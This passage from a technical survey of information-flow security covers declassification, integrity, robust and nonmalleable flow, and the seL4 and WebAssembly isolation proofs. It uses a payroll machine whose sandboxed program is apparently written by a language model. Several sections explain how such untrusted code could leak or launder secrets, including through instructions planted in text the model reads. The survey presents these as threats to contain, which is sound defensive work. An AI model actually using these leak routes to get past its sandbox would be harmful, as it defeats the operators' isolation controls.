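The program never executes the declassification, but `ana` still counts as a marked expression. The definition therefore compares only payrolls in which Ana earns the same, so the leak in the other branch never produces a difference.

The other three principles are not enough to make a definition useful. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate this with a naive rule that calls a program secure if, for any two runs, either the observer sees the same thing in both or at least one run executes a declassification. The rule satisfies semantic consistency, conservativity and monotonicity, but it would allow a program to release one average and then publish the entire payroll file. Sabelfeld and Sands do not insist that every definition satisfy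 all four principles, but they treat a failure as a sign of a possible weakness that the designers should explain.

### Combining the answers

Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Localized Delimited Release*, combine the requirements on what may be released and where. Their definition tracks the set of expressions that the program has declassified so far. As long as two starting memories agree on every expression in that set, the public variables must stay equal in both runs. The set is empty at first, so nothing secret may become public before the first declassification. A declassification that never runs adds nothing to the set, so it doesn't permit any release.

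The table compares how the three definitions treat programs based on the payroll example.

| Program | Delimited release | Gradual release | Localized delimited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| releases the average | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| overwrites every salary with Ana's, then releases the average | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| publishes Ana's salary, then declassifies it | accepts | rejects | rejects |
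| publishes Ana's salary and contains a declassification of it that never runs | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| saves Ana's salary and sets it to 0, declassifies the 0, then restores the salary and publishes it | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| releases the averages with and without Ana, then computes her salary | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The two definitions that take location into account give different results for the fifth program. Gradual release rejects it because the observer learns nothing from the 0 and learns Ana's salary from an ordinary assignment. Localized delimited release accepts it because the assignment comes after a declassification of `ana`, which allows the program to publish the variable's starting value from that point on.

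Combining the requirements makes the new definition violate monotonicity. Consider a program that sets a secret variable `spare` to 0 and then, depending on Ana's salary, executes either `out := spare` or `out := 0`. The result is 0 either way, so the program is harmless. If the programmer changes `out := spare` to `out := declassify(spare)`, the definition rejects the program. It counts the starting value of `spare` as released in one branch but not the other, although the program has already overwritten that value.

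It might seem simpler to check what and where separately. Mantel (2007), in *Controlling the what and where of declassification in language-based security*, proposed three separate conditions for these two dimensions. Askarov and Sabelfeld found a program that meets all three but still leaks a salary too early. Their scenario is a company that publishes its average salary and later, if it goes bankrupt, has to reveal the individual salaries to the authorities. The program works in four steps:

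1. It saves a copy of every salary.
2. It overwrites all the salaries with Ana's and releases the "average".
3. It restores the original salaries from the copy.
4. Some time later, it releases the individual salaries, as the policy allows.

By the end, the program has revealed only what the company meant to reveal, and every release happened at a marked point. But Ana's salary became public at the second step instead of the fourth. Localized delimited release rejects the program because it had declassified only the average by then. Payrolls 1 and 2 have the same average, but the program would publish 68,000 for one and 52,000 for the other.

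*Assuming You Knew* (Naumann, 2026) also includes conditions in its definition, which again rests on the observer's knowledge. Programmers write annotations to specify which value an observer may learn at that point in the program and under which condition. In one example, respondents give a sensitive yes-or-no answer, and the program flips a coin to decide whether to publish the real answer or a random bit. The annotation lets the public learn the answer only if the coin selected it.

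The work corrects a definition from 2018 whose main proof had a flaw. The researchers announced the flaw and a correction when they presented the paper. Naumann proved the corrected version in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, with help from an AI coding assistant, and found that some details of the announced correction were also wrong. Murray and colleagues had adapted the 2018 approach to multithreaded C programs, keeping the policy separate from the code so that one can check the program against its annotations and then, separately, the annotations against the policy.

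Such annotations can express a common password policy in which the observer may learn how many guesses someone has made and, while that number is below ten, whether the current guess is correct. Naumann warns that this policy is safe only if there are enough possible passwords. Ten different guesses have a one in a thousand chance of including a random four-digit code. If people choose evenly among twenty popular codes, guessing ten of those codes succeeds half the time.

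## Integrity and control over what is released

A password policy can limit how many guesses an observer may test, but somebody still chooses the guesses. Sabelfeld and Sands separate the question of who can influence a release from the questions of what a program releases, where and when. On the payroll machine, S chooses the table that R passes to the analyst, and nobody trusts S. The company needs a definition of integrity before it can require that an untrusted party not influence something.

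### Noninterference with the direction reversed

We test integrity by reversing the confidentiality test. We delete S's actions and check whether K and the host get different results. The host is the operating system and everything else on the machine except R and A, which S is allowed to influence. The policy has no arrow from S to K or to the host, so the purge definition already covers this case, with K and the host as the observers. If the machine satisfies the definition for both, no program in the sandbox can alter a signature, a system setting or a file that the host reads. Engineers can prove this with the same unwinding conditions, and the seL4 kernel has a proof of an integrity property of this kind.

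Biba proposed the reversal in 1977 as access rules that mirror those of Bell and LaPadula. A program may not read data less trusted than itself or write data more trusted than itself. In *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld give the example of an aircraft. The autopilot may send an estimated arrival time to the in-flight entertainment system, but nothing a passenger enters there may reach the autopilot.

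The definition for a single program reverses in the same way. Each variable is either trusted or untrusted, and any two starting memories that agree on the trusted variables must lead to final memories that also agree on them. Implicit flows also count. If `table` is untrusted and `approved` is trusted, the program `if table > 0 then approved := 1` violates integrity, even though it never copies `table` into `approved`.

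Confidentiality and integrity are separate properties, and a system can have one without the other. A payroll machine that lets S read the key file but not write to it protects the key's integrity but not its confidentiality. If the machine instead stops S from reading anything that K affects, but lets S write to the folder of software updates that K will sign, it protects confidentiality but allows S to tamper with what K signs.

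| Machine | Change what K does: does S see a difference? | Change what S does: does K see a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| S can read the key file | yes, so confidentiality fails | no, so integrity holds |
| S can write to the update folder | no, so confidentiality holds | yes, so integrity fails |

The second machine keeps the key perfectly secret. But S can still put its own code in the folder, and the company will sign that code and send it to customers.

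### Damage that the reversed definition misses

Integrity noninterference limits the influence of untrusted parties, so it does not cover damage that trusted code does by itself. Suppose R adds up ten salaries but starts with the second one by mistake. The total is wrong on every run, but no untrusted data affected it, so R satisfies the definition. Birgisson and colleagues repeat Sabelfeld and Myers's observation that a system can damage integrity without outside interaction, by computing incorrectly. Confidentiality has no similar problem, because a wrong answer that doesn't depend on a secret reveals nothing about it. To rule out errors like the one in R, the company has to prove that R is correct.

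Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Contamination is untrusted information reaching a trusted output, and it is the counterpart of a leak. Suppression is the loss of information that the output should have contained. Three programs that are supposed to copy a trusted value t to the output separate the two:

- `o := (t, u)`, where u is untrusted, causes contamination but no suppression, because t is still there in full.
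- `o := t xor n`, where n is random noise, causes suppression but no contamination, because the program has no untrusted input.
- `o := t xor u` causes both.

Suppression can be measured in bits. If a program should add ten random bits but skips the first, it suppresses one bit. If it instead adds an eleventh entry, which an attacker has filled with a random bit, it suppresses about 0.93 bits. The loss is slightly smaller because some totals reveal the attacker's bit. For example, a total of 0 means that every entry was 0.

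Suppression has no useful counterpart for confidentiality, and a release component may need to suppress information. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the information such a component leaks about a secret plus the information it suppresses always equals the information in the secret. If R publishes only the first 8 bits of an 18-bit salary, and every salary is equally likely, R leaks 8 bits and suppresses 10.

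An untrusted program can also withhold information. S might submit a table that omits a department whose average would embarrass its manager. The omission makes no difference to K or the host, so the machine keeps its integrity guarantee, but the analyst gets a misleading report.

If S submits nothing, the company has an availability problem, which Landwehr lists as a separate threat. Clarkson and Schneider keep availability apart from suppression because it concerns whether an answer arrives in time, not how much information it contains. The remedies differ too. An error-correcting code can repair a garbled message but not a cut wire. Running several copies of a program makes an answer more likely to arrive, but the copies may disagree. Integrity noninterference often doesn't cover availability even for K. If S can keep the processor busy forever, K never signs anything, and a definition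 that compares only runs that finish does not count this as interference.

The two-label version has another gap. It restricts only flows from untrusted to trusted data, so if R and the payroll file are both trusted, R may double every salary in the file. Birgisson and colleagues point out that noninterference cannot naturally express a rule that one party may not write to a particular resource, because it allows any change within a level. They add invariants, which are conditions relating memory at the end of a run to memory at the start, such as a requirement that the payroll file be the same at the end as at the start. Their monitor saves the values it needs at the start, checks each invariant just before the program ends, and blocks the program if a check fails.

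### What accepting sandbox output means

Suppose the company also wants a budgeting program to set next year's pay budget from the department averages in S's table. The budget is trusted and the table is not, so this would violate integrity noninterference. The company can allow it with an endorsement, which deliberately treats untrusted data as trusted. In a program, `x := endorse(e)` copies the value of an untrusted expression e into a trusted variable x.

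Birgisson and colleagues define delimited endorsement by reversing delimited release. For any two starting memories that agree on the trusted variables and on the value of every endorsed expression, the final memories must agree on the trusted variables. The budget may therefore depend on S, but only through the endorsed averages. As with release, a program could misuse endorsement by first overwriting an endorsed expression with other untrusted data, so their monitor checks that the expression still has its starting value when the program endorses it.

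By endorsing the table, the company accepts whatever budget results from any table S could submit. It can check the table first, for example by requiring each average to be between 20,000 and 300,000. This limits which tables S can use, but it does not ensure that the averages are correct. If the true average is 50,000 and S writes 80,000, the table passes the check and the department gets too large a budget.

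Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, formalize this idea as a theorem. They consider an attacker that runs alongside a program, can read every public variable and can change every untrusted one at any step. They prove that, for every program that passes their type checker, any such attacker is equivalent to a much weaker one that only supplies values at endorsements and reads the results of declassifications. They checked the proof in about 5,000 lines of Rocq, but it does not cover leaks through whether a program finishes.

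A reviewer can therefore check each endorsement by asking what the worst possible value would do. This is easy for a number between 20,000 and 300,000. But if the company takes code from S and runs it on the host, that code could be any program, so the endorsement covers everything a program can do there.

### Who can cause a release

Declassification needs integrity too, because untrusted data may influence when a program releases a secret. *Who Can Declassify?* (Lux and Mantel, 2008) describes a shop that sells films both online and from a vending machine. The shop keeps a film secret until the bank confirms payment, but preferred customers at the vending machine get it without waiting. The shop doesn't make this exception online, because it trusts the website's method of identifying customers less.

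One version of the shop's program handles vending-machine and online purchases in separate branches and checks for preferred customers only in the vending-machine branch. A shorter version reads the payment data from either source into the same variable, then releases the film if the bank confirms or the customer is preferred. An online customer can therefore get the film without paying by pretending to be preferred. Both versions release the same film at a marked declassification and differ only in whose input can cause the release. Lux and Mantel propose a principle called protection, under which no action by an attacker whom the policy excludes can affect a declassification.

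### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers had already given a general definition in 2001. A system satisfies robust declassification if an active attacker, who interferes with it, learns no more than a passive attacker, who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers illustrate a failure with a single line:

`p := u * s`

Here s is secret, p is public, and u is an untrusted variable that starts at 0. A passive attacker always sees 0, but an active attacker can set u to 1 and read s.

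Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic later stated the requirement for programs that contain untrusted code. Write c[a] for a trusted program c with the untrusted code a inserted into it. In a simplified form that assumes every run finishes, c satisfies robust declassification if, for any two starting memories that agree on the public variables and any two pieces of untrusted code a and a′:

if the observer sees the same thing when c[a] starts from either memory, then the observer also sees the same thing when c[a′] starts from either memory.

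To show a violation, we need four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two versions of the untrusted code. On the payroll machine, c includes R, the untrusted code is S, and the observer is A. The secrets are the two payrolls from the laundering example, which have the same average but different salaries for Ana.

| Code in the sandbox | A sees with payroll 1 | A sees with payroll 2 | Can A tell the payrolls apart? |
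|---|---|---|---|
| computes the average | 50,000 | 50,000 | no |
| submits Ana's salary as the average | 68,000 | 52,000 | yes |

The payroll machine therefore fails. Having R reject values outside a plausible range would not help, because all four numbers are plausible. As long as S reads the payroll and R releases a value that S computed, replacing S's code changes what the analyst can learn.

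Robust declassification also accepts programs that release far too much. If R ignores S and always sends the analyst the whole payroll file, nothing S does can make the analyst learn more, so the machine satisfies the definition. Sabelfeld and Sands similarly note that declassification is vacuously robust without active attackers. The company therefore needs to limit what R releases as well as who can influence the release.

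The four-run definition also rejects some harmless programs. Suppose S cannot read the payroll and only supplies two words. R checks whether a department is over budget, then prints the first word if it is and the second if it isn't. The analyst learns the answer, as the company intended, if S supplies "yes" and "no", but learns nothing if S supplies "yes" twice. Changing the second "yes" to "no" therefore lets the analyst learn more, so the program violates the definition, although S can never make R reveal more than the intended answer.

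Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, call such a wasted opportunity an inept attack and add conditions to exclude it. Kanniwadi and Myers avoid the problem by requiring only that, for every active attacker, some passive attacker could produce the same behaviour. A passive attacker who sees the original "yes" or "no" already knows the answer, so they can work out what any other pair of words would have shown.

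### Letting endorsed data influence a release

Strict robustness excludes many useful programs. A password checker, for example, has to reveal whether a guess is correct. The guess comes from somebody the system doesn't yet trust, so that person influences what the program releases.

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic therefore introduced qualified robustness, which lets untrusted data influence a declassification if the program endorses the data first. The password checker can endorse the guess, compare it with the password and declassify the result. An attacker can then affect the release only through the guess.

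This repair removes any guarantee about the endorsed value itself. On the payroll machine, R can endorse S's table and then declassify it. The machine now satisfies qualified robustness, yet S can still submit Ana's salary as the average. The company gains only that a reviewer can now find in R's code where S influences the release.

Even the password checker remains vulnerable. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a version with three steps:

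1. It endorses the guess.
2. It compares the endorsed guess with the stored password.
3. It declassifies the result of the comparison.

Suppose a programmer labels the guess in a password checker as secret, and the code that calls the checker is malicious and may handle the password but not reveal it. This code can pass the password itself as the guess. A tool that tracks labels accepts this because the code only moves a secret into a secret variable. The program then compares the password with itself, and the attacker logs in without learning the password.

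### Nonmalleable information flow

Cecchetti and colleagues trace the problem to the endorsement, which treats the guess as something the attacker made up, even though the attacker could not have made it up without knowing the password. The paper proposes a rule called transparent endorsement, under which a program may endorse data only if whoever supplied the data could have read it. To satisfy this rule, the programmer has to label the guess as readable by the person guessing. Copying the password into the guess would then reveal a secret, so an ordinary label check rejects the copy.

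Their other example is an auction with sealed bids. Alice bids 100. Bob isn't allowed to see her bid, but he can submit a bid that the system computes as Alice's bid plus one. The auctioneer endorses both bids, compares them and announces that Bob has won, so he wins at the lowest possible price without reading Alice's bid. Kanniwadi and Myers call this mauling, which means changing data by a rule that depends on information one cannot see. They note that ordinary Unix file permissions allow mauling too, since a program that may write to a file but not read it can still erase the first part. The name "nonmalleable" comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn an encrypted message into an encryption of a related message without knowing what it says.

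Nonmalleable information flow combines the two restrictions. A program may declassify data only if the data are trusted enough, and may endorse data only if the data are not too secret. Cecchetti and colleagues built these rules into a small programming language and proved that every program its type checker accepts satisfies the combined property. Robust declassification on its own was guaranteed only for programs without endorsements.

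Kanniwadi and Myers restate all these properties in terms of attackers. A program satisfies a property if, for every attacker with full powers, some weaker attacker could produce the same trusted outputs and reveal the same information.

| Property | What the weaker attacker may do while the program runs |
|---|---|
| Noninterference | neither read nor change any of the program's variables |
| Robust declassification | read public variables, but change nothing |
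| Transparent endorsement | put values of its own into untrusted variables, but read nothing |
| Nonmalleable information flow | read public variables and put values of its own into untrusted ones, but not values computed from data it cannot read |

In the auction, an attacker of the last kind doesn't know Alice's bid, and so can't reliably bid one more, as Bob did. The restatement also depends only on a program's behaviour, whereas the 2017 definition depends on which endorsements the program performs. For example, if the auction announced the same result whatever the bids were, Bob's trick would have no effect. The restatement accepts that program, but the 2017 definition rejects it.

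On the payroll machine, S's table is both secret, because it depends on the payroll, and untrusted, because S computed it. Cecchetti and colleagues proved that in their language such data always remain secret and untrusted. Endorsing the table would not be transparent, even though S read the payroll, because the relevant party is whoever determined what S does. That could be the language model or someone who planted instructions in a text that the model read. Neither is allowed to see the payroll file, but through S either can submit a table that depends on it, much as Bob submitted a bid that depended on Alice's. If R endorses and releases that table, the machine violates nonmalleable information flow.

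The company can satisfy the property by changing the order of work. Instead of reading the payroll, S writes a query, such as "average salary by department", using only the column names. R endorses the query, runs it on the payroll file and declassifies the answer. This replaces the arrow from P to S with one from P to R. The endorsement is transparent because S's author could have read everything in the query.

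A drawback of the new design is that S can no longer adapt to the data. If one department records monthly pay and another records annual pay, S cannot detect this and correct for it. R must also be able to run queries, so the company must trust more code.

Nonmalleable information flow does not restrict which query S writes. S can request Ana's salary, and since the request doesn't depend on the payroll, the machine still satisfies the property. R therefore has to accept only certain queries, such as averages over whole departments. Even then, S may read answers that R has already made public and use them to choose further queries whose averages together reveal one salary.

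## What verified kernels and sandboxes prove

R's rules about which queries to accept are useless if S can read R's memory or overwrite R's code. The kernel, the core of an operating system, has full control of the hardware and must prevent this. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it provides little more than threads, memory protection and messages, and leaves files, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. It is small enough for engineers to prove theorems about its actual code.

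The basic theorem, which the developers finished proving in July 2009, is functional correctness: the kernel's C code does only what a formal specification allows. For every starting state s and every sequence of events α,

execution(C code, s, α) ⊆ execution(specification, s, α),

where execution gives the set of states that can result. Engineers can therefore prove a security property of the simpler specification and carry it over to the C code, as long as refinement preserves the property. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, did this for information flow. Their theorem covers all 8,830 lines of C. By contrast, the proof for INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial separation kernel, covers a detailed model that people wrote by hand and compared with the code informally.

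### Integrity: no change without a right

A program on seL4 can refer to a kernel object only through a capability, an unforgeable reference that carries rights. An access policy, pas, assigns every object and memory location to a subject, such as S or K, and lists the rights each subject has over the others. These rights include reading, writing, sending a message and granting (passing on capabilities).

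Sewell and colleagues proved two theorems about these rights in 2011. Let s be any state that satisfies the kernel's invariants (the conditions that always hold in a working kernel), and let s′ be any state reachable from s in one step.

- Authority confinement: if refined(pas, s), then refined(pas, s′).
- Integrity: if refined(pas, s), then integrity(pas, s, s′).

Here refined(pas, s) means that pas lists at least the rights that exist in s, and that no subject may grant capabilities to another. The condition integrity(pas, s, s′) means that the rights of the running subject permit every difference between s and s′. Authority confinement keeps refined true after each step, so integrity holds for runs of any length.

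If S has read-only access to a page belonging to P, nothing belonging to P changes while S runs, whatever system calls S makes. This is close to Rushby's local respect condition. Integrity in this sense is a property of individual runs, because one forbidden change in one run would refute the theorem. This guarantee does not stop S from reading the key.

### Reading the policy off the access rights

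The information-flow theorem also needs a list of arrows. The company does not write these directly. Murray and colleagues compute them from the access policy, with one partition for each subject:

1. For each partition, find its extent, the set of subjects it can directly learn about. This contains the partition's own subject, every subject it may read, and every subject whose state the kernel would reveal to it through a system call.
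2. Draw u ⇝ v if u's rights let it change anything that belongs to a subject in v's extent.

On the payroll machine, P, S and R could each keep a page that the next partition may read.

| Partition | May read | Extent | Arrow into the partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | only its own memory | K | none |
| S | a page of P's | S, P | P ⇝ S |
| R | a page of S's | R, S | S ⇝ R |
| A | a page of R's | A, R | R ⇝ A |

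This is exactly the payroll policy. But suppose the engineers also let S send R a notification when the table is ready. S can now change something that belongs to R, and R is in A's extent because A reads R's page, so Step 2 adds the arrow S ⇝ A. The theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that everything A learns from S has passed through R. The engineers can avoid the extra arrow by having R check S's page at the start of each turn instead.

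The scheduler is a partition too. It has an arrow to every other partition because a partition can tell that it is running. No other partition has an arrow to the scheduler, since otherwise information could pass through it from any partition to any other. The kernel also must consult the scheduler's records to find out which partition made a system call. Earlier definitions determined an action's domain from the action alone, as dom(a). *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2012) makes the domain depend on the state as well, so that the theorem covers leaks through scheduling decisions.

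### Comparing two starting states

The purge definition fits seL4 badly because it deletes K's actions. The seL4 scheduler gives each partition turns of fixed length in a fixed order that every partition is allowed to know. S therefore always knows how often K has run, and deleting K's turns would produce a run that cannot happen.

Von Oheimb (2004), in *Information Flow Control Revisited*, had proposed a different property, nonleakage, for systems where the concern is that secrets already present might leak, rather than that someone might notice an event. Nonleakage compares two runs of the same length from two different states. Murray and colleagues adapted it for kernels. Let s ~p t mean that everything in p's extent is the same in s and t, and let part(s) be the partition running in s. If each state has one successor, let sources(n, s, p) be the set of partitions that may pass information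 to p during the next n steps from s. This is Rushby's sources function, with the partition running at each step in place of dom(a).

Nonleakage then requires, for all n, all partitions p and all reachable states s and t:

if s and t look the same to the scheduler and to every partition in sources(n, s, p), then the states n steps later look the same to p.

If two runs start from states that differ only in the key, S's view is the same in both, however long they last, because K has no arrow to S and so is never among the sources for S. The clearing machine, on which S could tell whether K had signed something, also fails the definition, because K's decision to sign is part of K's memory and the two runs can start from states that differ in that decision. S may learn only how many turns K had, which the schedule fixes in advance.

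Nonleakage does not cover runs that never finish, but this does not weaken the guarantee here. The functional correctness proof shows that every kernel operation finishes, and a timer interrupt ends every partition's turn.

To prove the property, Murray and colleagues check single steps. For all partitions p and reachable states s and t, if

- s ~p t,
- s and t look the same to the scheduler, and
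- s ~part(s) t, in case part(s) ⇝ p,

then every possible next state of s must look the same to p as every possible next state of t. They proved this condition equivalent to nonleakage. If the running partition has no arrow to p, the integrity theorem does most of the work: the step changes nothing that p can see from either state. If it has an arrow, they have to show that the kernel reads only what it may reveal to the running partition. The hardest cases were system calls such as sending a notification, where the kernel has to read the receiver's state and must not let the sender learn anything from it.

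Adding local respect to this condition gives noninfluence, von Oheimb's combination of nonleakage and noninterference. In 2012, Murray and colleagues left open whether their conditions also imply van der Meyden's stronger definitions for intransitive policies.

### Free choices in the specification

If a specification leaves a visible choice open, the C code that refines it could use a secret to make that choice, which would leak the secret. This problem is called the refinement paradox. The step condition rules it out because it applies to every possible next state, even when t is the same state as s. Any two states that can follow s must therefore look the same to every partition, so a specification that leaves a visible choice open fails the condition.

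seL4's original specification did leave such choices open. In several places the C code made a choice visible to programs on the basis of data that the specification did not record. Murray and colleagues had to add that data to the specification and prove functional correctness again. Some choices remain open, such as how the kernel numbers address spaces internally, but the kernel never reveals them. The effort brought an extra guarantee. If S could learn something from the kernel's own working memory, that leak would have appeared as a visible free choice, so the theorem rules out such leaks too.

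### What changed in the kernel

The original scheduler leaked information through its decisions, so the developers added the fixed schedule. The only other change to the C code was a minor one to simplify the proof. The other problems they found led to restrictions on how the company may set up the machine.

Capability deletion was one of the less obvious information leaks. seL4 destroys an object when the last capability to it is deleted. If S and K each start with a capability to the same object, S can learn whether K has deleted its copy by deleting its own and checking whether the object disappears. The solution is to keep a spare copy that no partition can reach for every capability that crosses a partition boundary, so S's copy is never the last one.

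The kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts, the signals devices send to the processor, from another's. The theorem therefore holds only if the company disables all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly. Synchronous messages, where the sender waits for the receiver, carry information both ways, so the computed policy contains an arrow in each direction.

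Despite these restrictions, programs inside a partition can create threads, share memory and pass capabilities among themselves, and a partition can run an entire modified Linux system. The theorem assumes that all code in the partitions is malicious, cooperates to break the policy, and was written with knowledge of the configuration and the kernel's code. It therefore covers any code a language model might write.

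However, the boundaries between partitions cannot change. A privileged program sets them up and then destroys itself, and the theorem applies from then on. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* adds that confidentiality holds between the scheduler's domains, not between arbitrary threads. If the payroll machine runs forty generated programs one after another in the same partition, the theorem does not rule out the fortieth reading data the first left behind.

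### Everything the theorem assumes

Murray and colleagues state the result formally as

invariants(s₀) ∧ refined(pas, s₀) ∧ only-timer(s₀) ∧ spare-copies(pas, s₀) → nonleakage(C code),

where s₀ is the state after setup, and refined here also covers the requirement that the policy be well formed for every subject. The four conditions on the left are explicit. Other assumptions are implicit in the model of the machine, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists most of them. The table gives an example of what could go wrong on the payroll machine if each one were false.

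| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The setup program gives out only the rights in the policy | S starts with a capability to the key's memory |
| Only the timer interrupt is on | S notices interrupts from K's devices |
| Spare copies exist of capabilities that cross boundaries | S learns whether K has deleted a capability |
| No device writes to or reads from memory by itself, or such devices behave correctly | S tells a network card to copy K's memory |
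| Partitions do not communicate through outside devices | S writes salaries to a disk that A can read |
| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, starts the kernel correctly | the kernel's invariants are false from the start |
| The few hundred lines of assembly code are correct | the kernel returns to S with K's registers still loaded |
| The compiler and linker are correct | the machine code omits a check that the C code makes |
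| The hardware matches the model, and the kernel manages its caches and address-translation buffers correctly | S reads a page after losing the right to it |
| The conditions for the kernel's own use of virtual memory are complete | a case that people overlooked corrupts the kernel |
| Programs can read only the registers and memory pages in the model | S finds K's data in a register that the kernel never clears |
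| Timer interrupts keep arriving | S never gives up the processor |
| The machine uses a single processor core | a second core runs S while the kernel is working for K |
| The proof checker works and its logic is consistent | the theorem is false |

The theorem also treats some facts as public: the schedule, the passing of time in timer ticks, and the existence of the other partitions.

Engineers have since removed one of these assumptions on some machines with a tool that proves that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code should. Other assumptions have needed new work, as on 64-bit Arm processors, where floating-point and virtual-machine registers can keep their contents when the kernel switches between programs. Barry (2026) reports that the security proofs needed new techniques to deal with these registers.

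The remaining assumptions matter in practice. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every part that the proofs do not verify, including boot code and assumptions about the hardware and compiler. According to *seL4 News*, release 17.0.0 followed an audit of the code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations. It included security fixes, and the Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

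Proofs about programs that run on seL4 also need facts about how its system calls behave. Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has yet proved that the formal specification meets the descriptions of system calls in seL4's manual. To prove that R handles its inbox correctly, for example, the company would have to assume that a call to receive a message changes nothing else that R relies on. Sison and colleagues have almost finished proving such facts for some system calls.

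### Time protection

The seL4 model counts timer ticks but does not represent how long anything takes, so the theorem does not cover timing channels. Murray and colleagues name several that existed in the kernel, including caches shared between partitions. Another arises when K makes a system call just before its turn ends. The kernel does not respond to interrupts while handling the call, so S starts late by an amount that K can influence. Refusing system calls near the end of a turn would close this channel if engineers know the kernel's longest possible running time.

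Ge and colleagues later built a general defence, time protection, into an experimental version of seL4. It treats all hardware that affects speed in one of two ways:

- It divides larger caches between partitions, by giving each partition memory addresses that use different parts of the cache.
- It clears smaller structures inside the processor core at each switch, then waits until a fixed time before starting the next partition.

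Closing every channel requires hardware support. Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors Ge evaluated had no instruction to clear some of these structures, so certain channels could not be closed. Software can try to fill a cache with harmless data instead, but Sison's group found it infeasible to verify this without an exact model of the cache's rule for discarding data. Cheshire, an experimental RISC-V processor, now has an instruction that clears all such state in the core and waits until a set time. It also has a cache that software can divide into parts and clear separately.

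*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that time protection can be proved for any hardware that follows an explicit contract of this kind. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) aims to extend the existing information-flow proofs, so it relies on the same fixed schedule. The researchers have formalised the hardware requirements and are adding them to seL4's proofs.

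Functional correctness compares only results, but two programs can give the same results while touching different addresses, and those addresses affect the caches. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, works on showing that the C code touches only addresses that a higher-level version of the kernel uses. As of 2026, the proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks is unfinished, and it will depend on hardware that meets the contract.

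### Which processors have which theorems

The proofs apply to particular configurations of the kernel. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the Foundation's later announcements.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes, since 2026 |
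| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no |
| 32-bit Arm with hardware support for virtual machines | yes | no | no |
| RISC-V with the newer real-time scheduling features | yes, since 2026 | no | no |

Only the Sabre Lite configuration is also listed with the proof about the compiled binary. According to Heiser (2026), an overview also titled *seL4*, verification still covers only a single processor core, although work on multicore configurations is in progress. A company whose payroll machine is an ordinary x86 server therefore has a proof that the kernel follows its specification, but no proof that S cannot learn K.

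### What software sandboxes prove

Some sandboxes rely on a compiler instead of a kernel to isolate programs. WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers and servers can run, gives each program its own block of memory. The compiler translates the program into machine code and adds checks that keep the program within that block. If the compiler omits a check, the program can access memory outside the block.

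Three projects prove that this cannot happen. VeriWasm checks the machine code after compilation, with a proof that any code it accepts stays within bounds. vWasm is a compiler with a proof that its output stays within bounds, whatever program it receives. Both cover control flow as well as memory accesses, because a program that can jump to an arbitrary address can skip the checks. WaVe is a verified runtime, the software that handles a program's requests to the operating system. Its proof guarantees that each request touches only the sandbox's own memory and the files and network addresses that a policy allows.

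A single run with an out-of-bounds access would refute any of these theorems. Like seL4's integrity theorem, they are therefore properties of individual runs, and weaker than noninterference.

Suppose the company runs S in such a sandbox and lets it read files in a folder called `work`. The signing service writes its log to the same folder.

| What S does | Check | Result if K has signed | Result if K has not signed |
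|---|---|---|---|
| asks to open `work/signing.log` | the file is in the permitted folder | allowed | allowed |
| asks for the contents | the destination is in S's own memory | allowed | allowed |
| reads the contents | the address is in S's own memory | "1 signature" | "0 signatures" |

Every access passes its check in both runs, so the memory-safety theorem holds. But S gets different results depending on what K did, which violates noninterference. If the log also recorded part of the key, that part could leak to S too.

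Rushby's access-control theorem requires that the system restrict each domain to its listed locations and that the lists fit the policy. Sandbox theorems of this kind establish most of the first requirement for S, but not the second, because they do not restrict what other programs put in the folder. The engineers could complete the argument by proving that nothing K affects ever reaches a file, network reply or host function that S can use.

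### Putting the permitted flows into the theorem

A system that has to communicate cannot satisfy plain noninterference, so its theorem has to allow for the communication. seL4's theorem does this through sources. If R runs and may influence A, the theorem compares only states that look the same to R, so A may learn anything that R could see.

Von Oheimb's analysis of the Infineon SLE66 smart-card chip proved nonleakage with specific exceptions. During the proof, he found that the chip could reveal either one encrypted value or the encryption key. The designers had accepted this because they had no practical way to prevent it. The chip locks itself completely straight afterwards, so an attacker never obtains both. Another exception is that an observer can learn which secret functions are available, though not their code.

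Komodo, a verified software monitor for Arm processors, protects enclaves, programs whose memory even the operating system may not read. An enclave has to return results to be useful. Komodo's noninterference theorem therefore treats certain information as deliberately released, including the value an enclave returns when it exits and the type of exception that interrupts it. In outline, such a release clause adds a condition to the comparison:

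if s and t look the same to the operating system, and the enclave releases the same values from both, then the next states also look the same to the operating system.

Everything outside the clause, such as the enclave's other registers and its private memory, must stay hidden. If R ran as an enclave, the clause would cover the average it returns, but it would also cover Ana's salary if R returned that.

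SeKVM, a verified version of Linux's KVM hypervisor, has a similar problem. It runs several virtual machines on one computer and protects them from the large, unverified part of Linux. A virtual machine still needs that part to reach disks and networks, so it encrypts its data before handing it over. The encrypted output depends on the secret data, so a plain comparison of two runs would count this as a leak.

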